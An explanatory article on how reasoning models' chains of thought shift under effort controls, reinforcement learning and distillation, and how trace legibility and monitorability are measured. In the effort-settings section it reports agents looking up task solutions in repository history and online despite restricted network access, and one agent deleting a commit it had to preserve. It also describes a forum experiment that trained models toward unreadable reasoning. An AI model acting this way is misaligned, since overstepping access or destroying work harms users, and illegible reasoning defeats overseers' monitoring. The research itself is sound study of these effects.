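# How a reasoning model's chain of thought changes under distillation or forced effort, and why the change is hard to explain

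## Reasoning traces, and what it means for them to shift

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out intermediate text before it gives its answer. OpenAI popularized the idea in 2024 with o1, and in January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-R1, whose intermediate text anyone could read. Most current language models now work this way, according to Raschka's *Controlling Reasoning Effort in LLMs*. Researchers call the intermediate text a chain of thought, and one instance of it, written for one prompt, a reasoning trace.

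The style of these traces changes when a user asks the model to think less, or when developers reward it for correct answers or train it on another model's traces. Some of the changes only save money. Others make the text hard to follow for people who read traces to find mistakes or watch for misbehaviour.

### From prompt to answer

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or parts of words. Given a prompt, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software running the model picks one, appends it to the text and runs the model again. A reasoning model generates text the same way, but it works on the problem before answering, often for hundreds or thousands of tokens. These tokens are its reasoning trace. The trace can influence the answer because the probabilities for each new token depend on all the text before it.

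The trace is otherwise ordinary text. Ronacher explains in *What Is Reasoning* (2026) that special markers separate it from the answer so that a program can send it to a separate stream and hide it if the company wishes. The markers do not make the model reason, and Raschka expects that the same training without them would give similar results.

Suppose the prompt asks when a train arrives that leaves at 14:40 and takes 95 minutes. An invented trace in full sentences might run:

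> The train leaves at 14:40 and the journey takes 95 minutes, which is one hour and 35 minutes. One hour after 14:40 is 15:40. Adding 35 minutes gives 16:15. Let me check by counting back. Ninety-five minutes before 16:15 is 14:40, which matches the departure time. The train arrives at 16:15.

And in clipped notes:

> Dep 14:40, +95m = 1h35. 15:40, then 16:15. Back 95m: 14:40, ok. 16:15.

Both versions convert the minutes, add them in two steps and check the result by subtraction. Real traces are less direct. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (Marjanović, Patel and colleagues, 2025) reproduces DeepSeek-R1's trace for a school problem about a robe that takes two bolts of blue fibre and half that much white. The trace reaches the correct total of three quite early, then reconsiders the phrase "half that much" three more times before it stops. Across the paper's tasks, such reconsiderations accounted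 for most of the difference in trace length.

Reasoning effort means any setting, instruction or limit meant to control how much a model reasons before it answers. In gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight models that OpenAI released in 2025, it is a line in the system prompt, such as "Reasoning: low". The line works because OpenAI trained the models to do a certain amount of reasoning when the prompt includes it.

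Much of what researchers know about traces comes from open models like these. Companies that sell closed models tend to return summaries of the reasoning. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito, 2026) left GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 3 Flash out of its comparison for this reason.

### Which training stages act on the trace

Developers train a reasoning model in stages, only some of which teach it to reproduce reasoning text. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes a family of models whose developers released the data along the way, so the order of the stages is public. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026) lists the stages for the reasoning version: pretraining, midtraining, an extension to longer texts, supervised fine-tuning on reasoning traces, preference tuning, and reinforcement learning.

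In pretraining, the model learns to predict each token in a large body of text from the tokens before it. DeepSeek-R1's base model was pretrained on 14.8 trillion tokens. Few of the documents need to be reasoning traces in the technical sense, but they include worked solutions and proofs, so the model learns how people write these.

Midtraining keeps the same objective and narrows the data, often to text rich in reasoning, so here too the reasoning text is a direct target. In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) continued the pretraining of Llama-3.2-3B, a small model from Meta, on mathematical web pages filtered for habits such as checking and backtracking. During later reinforcement learning, the model improved along the same path as Qwen-2.5-3B, an Alibaba model that had those habits from the start. Without the extra pretraining,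 Llama had lagged far behind.

Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to predict complete examples of prompt, trace and answer. If a trace has a thousand tokens and the answer fifty, and all tokens count equally, most of the training signal comes from the trace. For DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek used about 600,000 reasoning examples and 200,000 of other kinds at this stage. The simplest form of distillation is supervised fine-tuning of a student model on text that a teacher model wrote. The student can also learn from the teacher's token probabilities. Developers may also use preference tuning, which raises the probability of a better response relative to a worse one. This affects the trace whenever the trace is part of the response.

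In outcome-based reinforcement learning, the model writes several attempts at a problem, a program checks the final answers, and training makes the successful attempts more probable. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes the calculation for R1-Zero, a version trained this way without prior supervised fine-tuning. The model generated 16 outputs for each question. Each output's advantage was its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If four of the 16 are correct, a correct output gets an advantage of about 1.7 and a wrong one about −0.6.

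The reward in this recipe scored only the answer and the placing of the markers, but training still changes the wording of the trace, because the formula applies the advantage to the probability of the whole output. A trace that happened to precede a correct answer becomes more probable along with the answer, whether it is terse or rambling. Raschka writes that the recipe did not use the trace for training or updating the model, which is right about the reward but misleading about the update.

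Many real training runs also reward or penalize features of the trace directly. When training the full DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek-AI rewarded the share of words in the trace that were in the target language, because R1-Zero had mixed English and Chinese. They accepted slightly worse performance as a result. Other developers add a length penalty, which reduces the reward for longer reasoning. To attribute a style to reinforcement learning, one has to know which of these terms the reward included.

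### A shift as a change in probabilities

The same model can answer the train question in sentences on one run and in notes on the next, so two single traces are weak evidence of a shift. It is better to compare how probable each kind of trace is. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (Sullivan and Koller, 2026) therefore treats a model as a probability distribution over pairs of trace and answer, given a prompt. A distribution shift is a change in those probabilities for the same prompts.

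The usual measure of its size is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. For two distributions P and Q,

D(P||Q) = sum of P ln(P/Q),

where the sum runs over all possible outcomes. Take a model that used to write full sentences 80% of the time and notes 20% of the time, and that after some further training writes sentences 30% and notes 70% of the time. Then

D(old||new) = 0.8 ln(0.8/0.3) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.7) ≈ 0.53

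D(new||old) = 0.3 ln(0.3/0.8) + 0.7 ln(0.7/0.2) ≈ 0.58.

The value is in nats, the unit used with the natural logarithm. A value of 0.53 means that a style drawn from the old model is about 1.7 times as probable under the old model as under the new one, on a geometric average.

The order matters because P supplies the weights. D(old||new) averages over what the old model wrote, and it goes to infinity if the new model stops using one of the old styles altogether. D(new||old) averages over what the new model writes, and stays finite in that case. Sullivan and Koller put human language first and the model second when they define drift, while the training formula for R1-Zero puts the model in training first and a reference model second. To keep the two models close, the formula subtracts a small multiple of the divergence from the objective that training maximises, rather than from the reward.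 This constraint was weak. The multiplier was 0.001, and the developers replaced the reference with the latest version of the model every 400 steps, so the constraint limited the pace of change more than the total.

The example doesn't involve any change in accuracy, so the model could score 90% on a benchmark both before and after the shift. Average length could also stay the same if the notes cover more steps. In that case, neither the benchmark score nor a token count would reveal the change.

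Sorting traces into just two groups, sentences and notes, is a simplification. Grouping outcomes can lower a KL divergence but never raise it, so the divergence over whole traces is at least 0.53 and may be much larger. Nobody can add up the terms for every possible trace. A researcher with access to both models can estimate the total from samples, but the probabilities for human language aren't available. So although Sullivan and Koller define drift as a divergence, they instead measure how well other models can follow the text.

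### Length, wording, habits and meaning

A divergence measures the size of a shift but doesn't show what changed. At least four things can change: the length of the trace, its wording, its habits of reasoning, and what its words mean. The train example shows that these can change separately. Deleting the subtraction at the end of the long version would remove a habit but keep the prose style. If the notes came to read "Dep 16:15", with "Dep" now standing for the arrival time, the meaning would change but the length and vocabulary would not.

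Measuring a trace's length in tokens requires knowing where the trace ends. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) plots accuracy against the combined length of trace and answer, so a longer answer would look like more reasoning. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports a worse problem. The smaller gpt-oss model wrote reasoning in all 1,000 responses with effort set to none, but the scoring program separated trace from answer only where the experimenters had asked for reasoning. It ran the two together, and 95 answers to logic problems came out as unreadable. Even a correct token count doesn't measure content, and a very short trace may contain only the answer.

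Researchers measure changes in wording by counting words and phrases. DeepSeek-AI noticed a sudden rise in the use of the word "wait" while training R1-Zero. Marjanović and colleagues computed the share of repeated five-word sequences in a trace and the variety of its vocabulary, corrected for length. They found more repetition and less variety on harder mathematics problems. Such measurements therefore change with the test questions, even if the model stays the same.

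Word counts also don't measure how a phrase affects the answer. In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) cut traces off after each step, had the model finish from there many times, and recorded how often it reached its original answer. In one geometry problem, two steps began "Alternatively, maybe" and raised the possibility of an error in the set-up. The earlier step did not change the chance of reaching the final answer, but the later one, which found a wrong sign in a coordinate, raised it from about 52% to about 94%. Judge models (language models that grade text) often failed to identify the steps that mattered.

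Researchers measure reasoning habits by labelling them in the trace. Gandhi and colleagues had a judge model mark four: verification, backtracking, setting subgoals, and working backwards from the goal. Separating the habits takes careful rules. For example, *Apriel-Reasoner* (2026) instructs its classifier to label checking a result as verification, but abandoning a failed approach for another as backtracking. Labelling misses habits that the model no longer states. Late in training, Gandhi and colleagues' Qwen model stopped writing remarks such as "8*35 is 280 which is too high" and just ran through candidate solutions until one fitted. Stated verification fell, though the model was still, in effect, testing its results.

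How often a labelled habit appears also depends on the length of the trace. *BiasTrace* (2026) examined the larger gpt-oss model on questions that test for social bias, and found that traces averaged 24 tokens at low effort and 86 at medium. The share of traces containing an acknowledgment of possible bias rose from 1.5% to 7.1%. But at least half of the low-effort traces were empty and so could not contain one, which means some of the rise may only reflect longer traces.

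Shifts in meaning are the hardest to establish. Sullivan and Koller describe a small Llama model that, after reinforcement learning, wrote about the cost of a dog when the problem was about the cost of grooming it. They interpret this as a shift in what the words refer to. It could equally be a mistake, since the Llama models trained this way solved only about 23% of the test problems, and one trace isn't enough to tell which. Stronger evidence would be the same odd usage recurring in many traces that reach the right answer.

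The common substitute is a legibility score, which rates how well a reader can follow the trace. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) uses a judge model to rate legibility and, separately, coverage, which is whether the trace contains all the reasoning a person would need to produce the answer. A fluent sentence in which a familiar word has changed its meaning could still score well on legibility.

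Other researchers test how well readers can use a trace instead of asking for a rating. Sullivan and Koller showed other models a trace without the question, adding a tenth at a time, and had them guess at each stage what answer it was heading for. Roytburg and colleagues gave partial traces to weaker models and recorded how often those models then solved the problem. The larger gpt-oss model was the most accurate of the twelve they compared and wrote fairly concise traces, yet its traces ranked eleventh in usefulness to weaker models. A trace can score low because it skips steps, even if its language is ordinary.

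Judge scores can even reflect faults unrelated to the model's training. In 2025 the researcher Jose published high illegibility scores for DeepSeek-R1. In *r1 cot illegibility revisited*, the blogger nostalgebraist reran the same code with the same judge but used a different company to host the model. Mean illegibility dropped from about 4.3 to about 2.3, and the share of traces scoring 7 or more fell from 20% to zero. The model also answered more questions correctly on the new host, which suggests that the old one had been running it badly. Jose agreed that the hosting problem had contaminated his results.

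### One change, several possible causes

Even a sound measurement of a shift doesn't identify its cause. For the model that went from 20% notes to 70%, the divergence is 0.53 nats under each of three possible explanations. Its developers may have rewarded only correct answers, so nothing in the reward kept the model writing in full sentences. The model may instead have learned the notes from its data, either from people's jottings in the pretraining text or from an earlier model's shorthand in the fine-tuning examples. Or it may have been able to write both styles all along, and a line in the prompt or a little extra training changed which one it used.

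DeepSeek-R1 shows how hard it is to separate the influences in a model's training. R1-Zero's use of "wait" rose without supervised fine-tuning, which suggests that the reward caused the increase, but its base model had already been trained on trillions of tokens, which may also have contributed. The full R1 was trained on selected traces, some corrected by hand, and Marjanović and colleagues warn that this curation may have contributed a good deal to its human-like patterns.

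Gandhi and colleagues came closer to separating the two influences. They gave Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B identical reinforcement learning on a number puzzle. Qwen checked its work and backtracked more as training went on, and it reached about 60% accuracy. Llama did little of either and reached about 30%. When they fine-tuned Llama on example traces containing the habits before the reinforcement learning, it caught up with Qwen, even if the solutions in the examples were wrong. Reinforcement learning then made checking and backtracking more common, while the other two habits faded. So the habits came from the examples, and the reward affected how common each became. Someone comparing traces from just before and just after the reinforcement learning would have attributed both the habits and their frequency to the reward.

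## What changes when reasoning effort is constrained or forced

Changing the effort setting makes a model's traces longer or shorter without further training, so a researcher can test the same weights on the same questions at different settings. This makes the effects of effort settings easier to study than those of training, where outsiders often can't get the earlier version of the model. The results are still easy to misread, because a shorter trace may reflect different reasoning or just an earlier stop.

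### Five ways to control effort

The first is a trained label in the prompt, such as "Reasoning: low" in gpt-oss. The other two settings are medium (the default) and high. None of the three specifies a length.

Many other models have a setting that looks the same to the user, but the training behind it varies. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (Sun, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) lists the recipes that developers have disclosed. DeepSeek trained several specialist models under different length penalties and distilled them into DeepSeek-V4. Moonshot AI penalized its Kimi K3 model for going over a token budget set for each problem. Thinking Machines Lab gave its Inkling model a numeric effort level during reinforcement learning and penalized it for every token. Low effort in one model may therefore have little in common with low effort in another. These recipes also mostly control length, so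 they don't ensure that a higher setting does at least as well as a lower one on every problem.

A user can request shorter reasoning by adding a sentence such as "Use a very concise reasoning strategy" to the prompt. This needs no special training. The model responds to the request as it would to any other instruction, and nothing forces it to comply.

The software around the model enforces a hard cut-off. It counts tokens, stops the trace at the limit, adds the marker that closes the reasoning, and lets the model answer from what it has written so far. Alibaba documents this procedure for its Qwen3 models. If the prompt doesn't mention the limit, every token before the cut has the same probability as it would in an unlimited run, so the cut-off can change where the trace ends but not its style.

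Forced continuation, by contrast, makes the model reason for longer. When the model writes the marker that closes its reasoning, the program replaces it with a word such as "Wait", and the model continues. *Reasoning Shift* (Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev, 2026) cites earlier work in which this sometimes raised accuracy. In *Shorter Reasoning, Earlier Answers?*, Carlon, Ginis and Algaba (2026) tried a similar method with Qwen3-14B. They collected traces that had ended in a wrong answer, kept the first part of each, and either made the model answer at once or let it reason for up to tens of thousands more tokens. Answering at once recovered the correct answer on 20% to 30% of the questions, depending on the benchmark and where the trace was cut. Continuing recovered it on 27% to 38%, but between a third and just over half of the continuations returned to the original wrong answer.

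The fifth method, a length reward, changes the weights. During reinforcement learning, the developer combines the reward for a correct answer with a penalty for missing a target length. A published method called L1 uses

reward = correct − α |target − length|,

where "correct" is 1 or 0 and α sets the price of each token. With α = 0.002 and a target of 500 tokens, a correct response of 700 tokens earns 0.6. A correct response of 1,000 tokens earns nothing, the same as a wrong response of exactly 500. The formula doesn't mention wording, so any style that reaches the right answer at the right length will do.

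### Stopping two runs at the same point

Researchers often judge an effort control by plotting accuracy against the length of the finished traces. Carlon and colleagues object that such a plot can't show whether the control improves the answer reached after a given amount of reasoning or makes the model stop earlier. They ran each question under two conditions, stopped both runs at the same number of tokens, and compared the answers available at that point. They used the 198 questions in GPQA Diamond, a graduate-level science test with four options per question, and 500 from MMLU-Pro, a broader test with ten options per question.

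If a run had already finished, the researchers used the model's own answer. Otherwise, they closed the reasoning and took the answer letter to which the model then assigned the highest probability. When they tested this second method on finished traces, it matched the model's own answer at least 98% of the time.

The model answered more accurately the longer it reasoned before being stopped. On MMLU-Pro, Qwen3-14B scored 50.4% with no reasoning, 60.0% when stopped after 512 tokens, 70.8% after 2,048 and 76.6% after 8,192. It scored 76.8% when allowed to finish reasoning.

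This improvement might have come from the extra text alone, whatever it said. To check, Carlon and colleagues replaced the stopped traces with other text of the same length. They pooled the results over both tests and several stopping points:

| Text before the answer | Qwen3-14B | gpt-oss-20b |
|---|---|---|
| Original trace | 52% | 39% |
| The same tokens, shuffled | 43% | 33% |
| Random tokens | 39% | 31% |
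| Trace from a different question | 34% | 21% |

Shuffling the tokens lowered Qwen's score by nine points and gpt-oss's by six, so their order matters. A coherent trace about the wrong question lowered scores more than random tokens did, perhaps because the model took an answer from it. But all three substitutes destroy the trace's content as well as its style, so we can't tell from them whether clipped notes would have worked as well as full sentences.

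*Broken Chains* (Su, Purushothaman and colleagues, 2026) reports that cutting a trace short can make a model less accurate than not reasoning at all. Su and colleagues limited four models to a fraction of their usual tokens on mathematics problems. With half its usual tokens, DeepSeek-V3.2 solved 17% of the problems, against 53% when it had to answer without reasoning. Grok 4.1 still solved 83% with a tenth of its usual tokens. Su and colleagues suggest that an incomplete trace misleads the model. However, they don't describe a separate step in which the model answers after the cut, so some of the failures may be runs that never reached an answer. They also give no sample sizes. For now, the Qwen result is more reliable, though it comes from multiple-choice questions, where even a half-finished trace can point to an option.

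### A token limit in the prompt, and a request to be brief

Carlon and colleagues told Qwen3-14B how many reasoning tokens it could use and asked it to pick a suitable strategy. Its traces became 12% to 17% shorter, but the size of the limit made little difference. On GPQA Diamond, the median trace had about 3,740 tokens when the stated limit was 512 and 3,925 when it was 16,384. Fewer than 2% of the traces stayed within the 512-token limit. Accuracy at equal trace length barely changed.

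The model's internal activations did encode the limit stated in the prompt, at least initially. A classifier reading those activations at the end of the prompt could identify which of four limits had been stated with about 94% accuracy on GPQA Diamond. After 64 tokens of reasoning, its accuracy had fallen to chance.

A request for a very concise strategy and an early usable answer, without a number, had a larger effect. Each of the 500 MMLU-Pro questions was run eight times with this instruction and eight times without it, giving 4,000 pairs. The instruction reduced median trace length from 1,083 to 679 tokens. When both runs were stopped at 512 tokens, it raised accuracy from 59.7% to 63.5%.

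Part of this gain came from finishing sooner. With the instruction, the share of runs that had finished with a correct answer by 512 tokens rose from 18.2% to 31.9%. Accuracy rose much less, from 59.7% to 63.5%, because many unfinished runs also give the correct answer when stopped. The share of runs that were unfinished but gave the correct answer fell from 41.5% to 31.6%, so most of the additional correct completions replaced answers that would have been correct at the cut-off anyway.

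The instruction might also help at the moment of answering, because it is still in the prompt. Carlon and colleagues therefore removed it and had the model answer again from the same traces. The advantage shrank from 3.8 points to 3.1, and it divides up as follows:

| Finished by 512 tokens | Share of pairs | Difference in accuracy | Contribution to the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither run | 61.9% | +2.7 | +1.7 |
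| Only the concise run | 17.8% | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Only the ordinary run | 1.7% | −6.0 | −0.1 |
| Both runs | 18.7% | −0.3 | −0.1 |

(The contributions add up to 3.1 before rounding.)

The 2.7-point gain in the top row is the best evidence that the instruction changed the reasoning and not just its length, because neither run in those pairs had stopped. The effect is small, with a 95% interval from 0.6 to 5.0 points, and these pairs are a selected group in which both runs were long. At 2,048 tokens, the overall gain fell to 1.0 point, which could be chance. In a separate set of runs, for which no random seeds survive, the instruction made almost no difference on GPQA Diamond at 512 tokens. On MMLU-Pro, it lowered the score by two to three points once the model had 8,192 tokens or more. A brief style seems to help on one test when the token limit is tight and to hurt a little when the limit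 is generous.

### Where gpt-oss gains from lower effort

Carlon and colleagues let gpt-oss finish its run at low or medium effort and cut off its high-effort run on the same question at the same length. They compared the two across two model sizes, two tests and both lower effort settings. The finished runs were more accurate in all eight comparisons, by 14.5 to 26.3 percentage points. The gap was widest for the larger model on MMLU-Pro, where low-effort runs scored 75.5% and high-effort runs cut to the same length scored 49.2%.

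The comparison doesn't show that low-effort reasoning is better token for token, because it cuts off the high-effort run at the point where the lower-effort run finished. Stopping both runs at 512 tokens is fairer, and the lower settings then led by 2.8 to 19.0 points. The largest part of the lead always came from pairs in which only the lower-effort run had finished. For the larger model at low effort on GPQA Diamond, which had the 19-point lead, such pairs contributed 15.8 points, and pairs in which neither run had finished contributed 3.2. These unfinished pairs didn't show a difference clearly above or below zero in any of the eight comparisons. High effort could still be more accurate when allowed to finish.

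Finishing early also made the models overconfident. They gave the correct option a probability below one in 10,000 after 21% to 36% of the finished lower-effort traces, compared with 0.2% to 12% of the interrupted high-effort traces. A monitor that used the model's probabilities to spot doubtful answers would therefore do worse on the finished traces, even though more of their answers are right.

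### Ceiling or multiplier

In *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial*, Hu and Wang (2026) studied how gpt-oss divides its tokens between easy and hard problems. They gave both sizes of the model six kinds of task, from arithmetic to judgments about causes, and compared the length of the traces with the time people take on the same tasks. At all three effort settings, average trace length per task correlated with human response time at about 0.89, and the tasks kept the same order from shortest trace to longest. Hu and Wang conclude that the effort setting only limits the trace's length, and that training has already fixed how the model divides its tokens among problems.

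The test was weak because the effort setting hardly changed trace length on arithmetic and changed it only modestly elsewhere, so the division of tokens had little chance to change. Hu and Wang write that a stable result is uninformative if effort doesn't affect length. Their Bayes factors, which compare the evidence for a change with the evidence for none, were between 0.41 and 0.43, which is inconclusive by the convention they use.

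Other measurements of gpt-oss also fit badly with the idea that the effort setting is only a ceiling on trace length. A ceiling should not affect traces that are already short, yet the larger model's very short traces in *BiasTrace* more than tripled in length between low and medium effort. Nobody would set a ceiling low enough to explain that. The opening words of gpt-oss traces also differ between settings, well before a length limit would have any effect.

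Sun and colleagues describe effort as closer to a multiplier than a ceiling. They tested eight models, none of them gpt-oss, on mathematics, science and two sets of agent tasks, in which a model works through repeated calls and tools. To hold difficulty steady, they looked at tasks that a model solved at every effort setting. For GPT-5.6-sol on SWE-Bench Pro, a software engineering test, the average cost of these tasks rose from $0.27 to $1.24 as effort went up, and the number of calls rose from 14.7 to 28.4. If effort were a ceiling, the cost should have levelled off once the model had enough room to solve them.

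Turning reasoning off can be expensive too. On tasks that GPT-5.6-luna solved at every setting, it averaged 21.5 calls with no reasoning and 5.4 at low effort, and the runs without reasoning cost more than four times as much. The model wrote less in each call but made many more calls, and each one had to process the growing history again. The length of the reasoning in a single call is therefore a poor guide to how much work an agent does.

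Models also failed some tasks at higher effort that they had solved at lower effort. When effort went from high to extra high, GPT-5.6-sol solved five more of the 89 command-line tasks in Terminal-Bench but failed eight that it had solved before. On GPQA Diamond, Inkling solved a net 16 more questions at medium effort than at low, but it failed all four attempts at five questions that it had solved at low.

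Chance alone could produce losses like these. If a model has an 80% chance of solving a task at either setting, and runs once at each, it will pass at the lower setting and fail at the higher one 16% of the time. Sun and colleagues ran each agent task only once per setting, and they don't claim that more effort made any particular task harder. When they ran a further benchmark four times, such reversals occurred about as often as chance would predict. The same doubt applies to the Inkling questions, since a question that the model gets right one time in five at either setting would show that pattern of success and failure about 24% of the time. The study does establish that raising effort doesn't guarantee that a model will still solve the tasks it solved at lower effort.

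### Wording and checking at different settings

Carlon and colleagues compared the wording of gpt-oss-20b's first 256 reasoning tokens at each effort setting by counting features of the text. Low-effort traces had more digits, more mathematical operators and longer words, and fewer phrases that introduce an alternative strategy. By these counts, the model starts calculating sooner at low effort and considers fewer other approaches.

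Traces shorter than 256 tokens were sampled whole, so the sample includes the end of the solution for many low-effort traces but only the opening for most high-effort ones. A second test avoids this mismatch by having a classifier identify the effort setting from only the first 64 tokens of each trace, with shorter traces excluded. The classifier's balanced accuracy was 70%, compared with 33% for guessing among the three settings. The effort setting therefore affects how a trace begins as well as its length. The classifier was less accurate at detecting whether Qwen3-14B's prompt included a token limit, and by 512 tokens it did no better than chance.

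How much a model checks its work is harder to compare from the words alone. Carlon and colleagues counted phrases that suggest verification, but the counts did not agree with a judge model's labels. Counts of phrases that suggest backtracking agreed somewhat with the labels, and they neither rose nor fell steadily as effort increased.

Among agents, the increase in checking is clearer. Sun and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 label what the agents did and wrote at each step. On the software tasks, all eight models checked their work more often at the highest effort than at the lowest. Longer runs contain more checks, but evaluation's share of the labelled text also changed more than any other category's. The extra checks didn't always test the right thing. In a repository cleanup task that it had passed at a lower effort setting, GLM-5.2 checked more at maximum effort but failed because it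 rewrote the repository's history and deleted a commit it had to preserve.

The agents' strategies changed as well. In the original version of the software test, the solution to each task could be found in the repository's history, and GPT-5.6-sol read it on 16% of tasks at low effort and 75% at the highest. After the experimenters removed the history and restricted network access, the model still tried to look answers up online on 9% of tasks at low effort and 68% at the highest. Raising the effort setting may therefore change how the model solves a problem. These labels describe tool calls and statements in the output, so they don't show what the closed models' hidden reasoning looks like.

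Checking declines even when a trace gets shorter for reasons unrelated to effort. Rodionov and colleagues put long, irrelevant passages of Shakespeare before mathematics problems, or placed an unrelated problem earlier in the conversation. Across five models and two tests, traces for the same problem were up to 74% shorter. In Qwen3-32B, the Shakespeare passages shortened the part of the trace before the first candidate answer by about 12% and the part after it, where the model checks that answer, by about 36%.

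They then held the trace itself fixed. They took nearly finished traces, removed the last 64 tokens, and had the model write 64 new ones with different amounts of irrelevant text in the prompt:

| In the new 64 tokens | No added text | 16,000 tokens added |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning ends | 21% | 46% |
| "Wait" | 11% | 5% |
| "Alternatively" | 17% | 5% |
| "But" | 46% | 20% |
| "Maybe" | 23% | 9% |

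A trace that ends has less room for any of these words, so part of the decline is automatic. That can't explain all of it, because even if every "but" came from a trace that kept going, the word's rate among those traces would still have fallen from 58% to 37%. A model can write fewer words of doubt without a brevity instruction, an effort label or further training, so a comparison between effort settings has to keep the rest of the prompt the same.

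### Training with temperature, divergence and length targets

None of the traces described so far turned into gibberish. The evidence about gibberish comes from training. In a small project from late 2025, written up on an online forum, the experimenters tried to produce reasoning that worked but that people couldn't read. They took two models that DeepSeek had trained on R1's traces, with about 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, and applied reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, varying the sampling temperature, the KL coefficient and the length budget.

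Temperature controls how often the software picks improbable tokens. At a temperature of 1.5, with an added reward for unpredictable text, the smaller model scattered more and more stray words such as "Schedulers" and "Illuminate" through its solutions to school problems. Its accuracy stayed level or rose. The passages between the stray words were coherent and contained the steps needed for the answer, so the model had apparently learned to work around them. At 1.3, or without the added reward, few or no stray words appeared. On a larger set of problems, a model trained at 1.5 still wrote some nonsense after the experimenters lowered the temperature to 1, because training had changed the model's own probabilities.

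The KL coefficient multiplies the divergence from the reference model. The experimenters also tried negative values, which reward the model for diverging. The models often solved the problem in normal prose and then added a long tail of random or repeated characters, in one case hundreds of punctuation marks. This is an easy way to increase the divergence because it leaves the solution intact. At a temperature of 0.3, the output of models trained with a negative coefficient often stayed readable to the end, presumably because they rarely produced junk that training could reward.

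The length-budget experiment used the L1 reward on the larger model. After 8,000 training examples with targets of either 10 or 500 tokens, the model averaged about 270 tokens when the target was 10, with 86.5% accuracy, compared with 88.8% when the target was 500. With the longer target, it sometimes invented a second problem to fill the space. After longer training with a fixed target of 50 tokens, the model hit the target exactly but mostly stopped doing useful calculation. In another run, the targets shrank over time and the penalty applied only when a response missed the target by more than 50 tokens. Responses fell to about 180 tokens and accuracy dropped from a peak of 80% to 47%, but the text generally remained readable. None of the runs produced a compressed shorthand that still led to correct answers. A still larger model might produce one, so this result is better evidence about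 small models than about length penalties in general.

A commenter on the same forum was training Qwen3-4B-Thinking, a small Alibaba model, to forecast events on prediction markets. Its traces kept getting shorter, which the commenter thought was because the questions were too hard for reasoning to help. To stop this, they added a penalty that grew as the length of a trace moved further outside a range of 800 to 1,200 tokens. The model began to write sentences that sounded like analysis but made little sense. A range of 200 to 1,000 tokens gave normal traces, while a target of about 1,600 gave complete gibberish. Higher temperatures made the problem worse and made it appear sooner. The commenter thought that a model forced to write more than it can use fills the space with harmless filler.

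This is an anecdote, and the commenter had deleted the logs and kept only an example. The target of 1,000 plus or minus 200 tokens also demanded more text and allowed a narrower range than the target of 600 plus or minus 400. Either difference could have caused the gibberish, and a run at 1,000 plus or minus 400 would help to tell which did.

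## What changes when a model is trained on another model's reasoning

Distillation trains a student on a teacher's traces, which supply the wording that the length rewards in those training runs left models to find for themselves. The student picks up much of the teacher's vocabulary and many of its habits, though it copies some features better than others. Researchers disagree about which of the copied features make the student better at solving problems.

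### From the teacher's traces to the student's weights

The developer starts with a set of questions, often mathematics or programming problems whose answers a program can check. The teacher model answers each question, usually several times. The developer discards wrong answers and traces that loop or break off. The student model is then fine-tuned on every token of the remaining traces, with words like "Wait" given the same weight as the digits in a calculation.

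The student never receives the teacher's probabilities, only samples of its text. Even so, Yan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Distribution-Aligned Sequence Distillation for Superior Long-CoT Reasoning*, explain why the procedure pulls the student's distribution towards the teacher's. Let T and S be the probabilities that teacher and student assign to a whole response. The aim is to minimize

D(T||S) = sum of T ln T − sum of T ln S.

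Training the student can't change the first sum, which involves only the teacher. The second is the average of ln S over the teacher's responses. Developers can't compute that average over every possible response, so they sample one or a few and minimize −ln S for those. A response's probability is the product of its token probabilities, so −ln S is a sum of one term per token, which is the ordinary supervised fine-tuning loss.

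Filtering for correct answers changes the style the student learns, even if nobody scores style. Suppose a teacher writes notes 70% of the time and full sentences 30% of the time, and answers correctly after 60% of its notes and 90% of its sentences. Notes then make up 0.42/(0.42 + 0.27), or 61%, of the correct responses, so a student that copied the filtered data perfectly would write notes less often than its teacher does.

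The temperature used to sample the teacher's responses also affects how well the student performs. Yan and colleagues drew 50,000 mathematics responses from the larger gpt-oss model at a temperature of 0.6 and 50,000 at 1.0, and trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on each set. They tested it on AIME24 and AIME25, the 2024 and 2025 papers of an American mathematics competition for school students. The responses sampled at 1.0 were more varied and harder for the student to predict, but training on them raised its score from 81.7% to 83.1% on AIME24 and from 71.9% to 76.1% on AIME25, compared with training on the other set. With a different teacher, the higher temperature helped on AIME24 and slightly hurt on AIME25. A low training loss is therefore a poor measure of how much a student has learned, since it may only mean that the teacher's text was repetitive.

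### Text the teacher never wrote

During training, the student predicts each token from text the teacher wrote, even where the student would have written something else. At test time, it predicts from its own text. Researchers call this mismatch exposure bias. If the student picks a word that the teacher would have avoided, it has to continue from a context that was missing from the training data, which makes another departure more likely. Zhu, Wang and Shen (2026), in *Failure Profiling and Reachable Trajectory Selection for Reasoning Distillation*, describe how such departures accumulate over a long trace.

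Even a small chance of diverging from the teacher at each sentence compounds over a long trace. Suppose each sentence has a 1% chance of taking the trace somewhere the teacher would not have gone, and the student never returns. After 100 sentences, 37% of traces would not yet have diverged, and after 400, fewer than 2%. Real students do sometimes return, and diverging isn't always a mistake, so these figures only illustrate why length matters.

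Yan and colleagues looked for the effect by having a distilled student answer its training questions again. They stopped each response at 1.5 times the length of the teacher's and counted how many reached that limit. The share was higher when the teacher's response was longer, which they take as confirmation that long traces make exposure bias worse. But the test measures only length, and long responses also tend to go with hard questions. On those questions, a second run of the teacher might well exceed the limit too, and Yan and colleagues don't report such a run.

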